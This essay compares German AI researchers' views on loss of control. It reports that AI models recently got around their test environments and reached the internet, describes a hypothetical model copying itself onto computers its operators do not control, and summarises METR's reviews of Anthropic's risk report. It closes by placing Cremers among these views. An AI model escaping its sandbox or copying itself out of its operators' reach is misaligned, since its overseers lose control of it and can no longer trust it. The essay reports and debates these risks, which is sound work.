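In the two months before the August briefing, AI companies had found that models had got around the limits of their test environments and reached the internet. When the moderator asked what losing control would look like, Geiping described a model that copies itself onto a computer its operators don't control, so that they lose track of it. He stressed that this was still hypothetical, and that whether it would happen was a question for the coming year. None of the recent cases had caused damage.

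Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at TU Darmstadt, disliked the way people talked about these incidents and urged them to avoid both euphoria and alarmism. In his view, saying that a model is "breaking out" suggests that it knows it is locked in, and talking about its motivation suggests that it has interests of its own, for which he sees no evidence. He said that if a car in a crash test went through the wall and hit a spectator, people would ask about the safety precautions rather than marvel at the car. He also reminded journalists that companies preparing to go public want to make money.

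Geiping replied that the word "motivation" hardly matters. A model rewarded for solving tasks may go online simply because that helps it solve them. He seems right, since a driver can lose control of a car with a stuck accelerator even though the car has no motives.

Kersting's crash test is a stronger point, and Geiping accepted much of it. He agreed that the developers could have used more secure test environments or disconnected them from the internet, and could have monitored more closely. But he explained that they had not taken more care because half a year earlier no model could have escaped. Models could then work on a task for only a few hours, but by the summer some could search for weaknesses for days or weeks. The precautions had become outdated within about six months, which is what Sonntag fears on a larger scale.

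Anne Lauscher, who studies trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg, argued that the risk grows when people give a model internet access, thousands of tools and more ambitious tasks, not just because the model becomes more capable. This is compatible with Geiping's account, since people give models these tools because the models have become good enough to use them. She welcomed the companies' openness about the incidents but noted that it also brings them publicity, and she asked for more independent tests.

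METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has since reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

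This fairly light review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything. A second METR team had far more access to internal data when it studied a related danger, AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team also judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

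So the reviewers' conclusion about the July models fits Kersting's calm, but their reasons fit Geiping's concern about the next year. When a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, we learn little about whether its successor will be safe. Nobody at the briefing or at METR believed a catastrophe was under way, but loss of control is a present concern because developers need better safeguards before more capable models arrive.

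### Where Cremers fits

Of these researchers, Krüger is closest to Cremers. Cremers's 2025 abstract on reconstruction and hallucination concerns output that people may trust even though it doesn't correspond to anything real, and Krüger worries about faulty systems that slowly change what people rely on. But Krüger also ranks this above other dangers and tells governments what to do about it, while Cremers is not on record as doing either.

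Like Ommer, Cremers expects progress to come from something other than ever bigger chatbots, in his case world models. The two may not agree on size, though, since a world model could be enormous. Sonntag told Müller he doubted that a better world model was what useful AI still lacked. For medical work he prefers systems with narrow tasks, such as recognising malignant tissue, whose results an expert can check. Cremers and Sonntag may each be right about their own field, because a doctor has time to look at a scan again, while a self-driving car can't wait for an expert to approve each turn.

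Gasser's and Cremers's views on autonomous weapons are harder to compare. Gasser wants to ban these weapons, and Cremers co-founded a company that supplies software for military drones. This doesn't show that they disagree, because the software can make a drone wait for a human operator's approval before takeoff, and Gasser did not define which weapons he meant. Cremers has not publicly said which autonomous weapons, if any, he would ban.

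Cremers's known statements also don't show where he stands on extinction, loss of control, the 2023 pause or the pacing proposals of 2026. He could agree with Rehm that the pause letter was hype, or with Hutter that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, without contradicting any of them. His affiliations don't indicate his position either, since he shares a university with Gasser, a research centre with Nyholm and Ommer, and a European network with Hutter.
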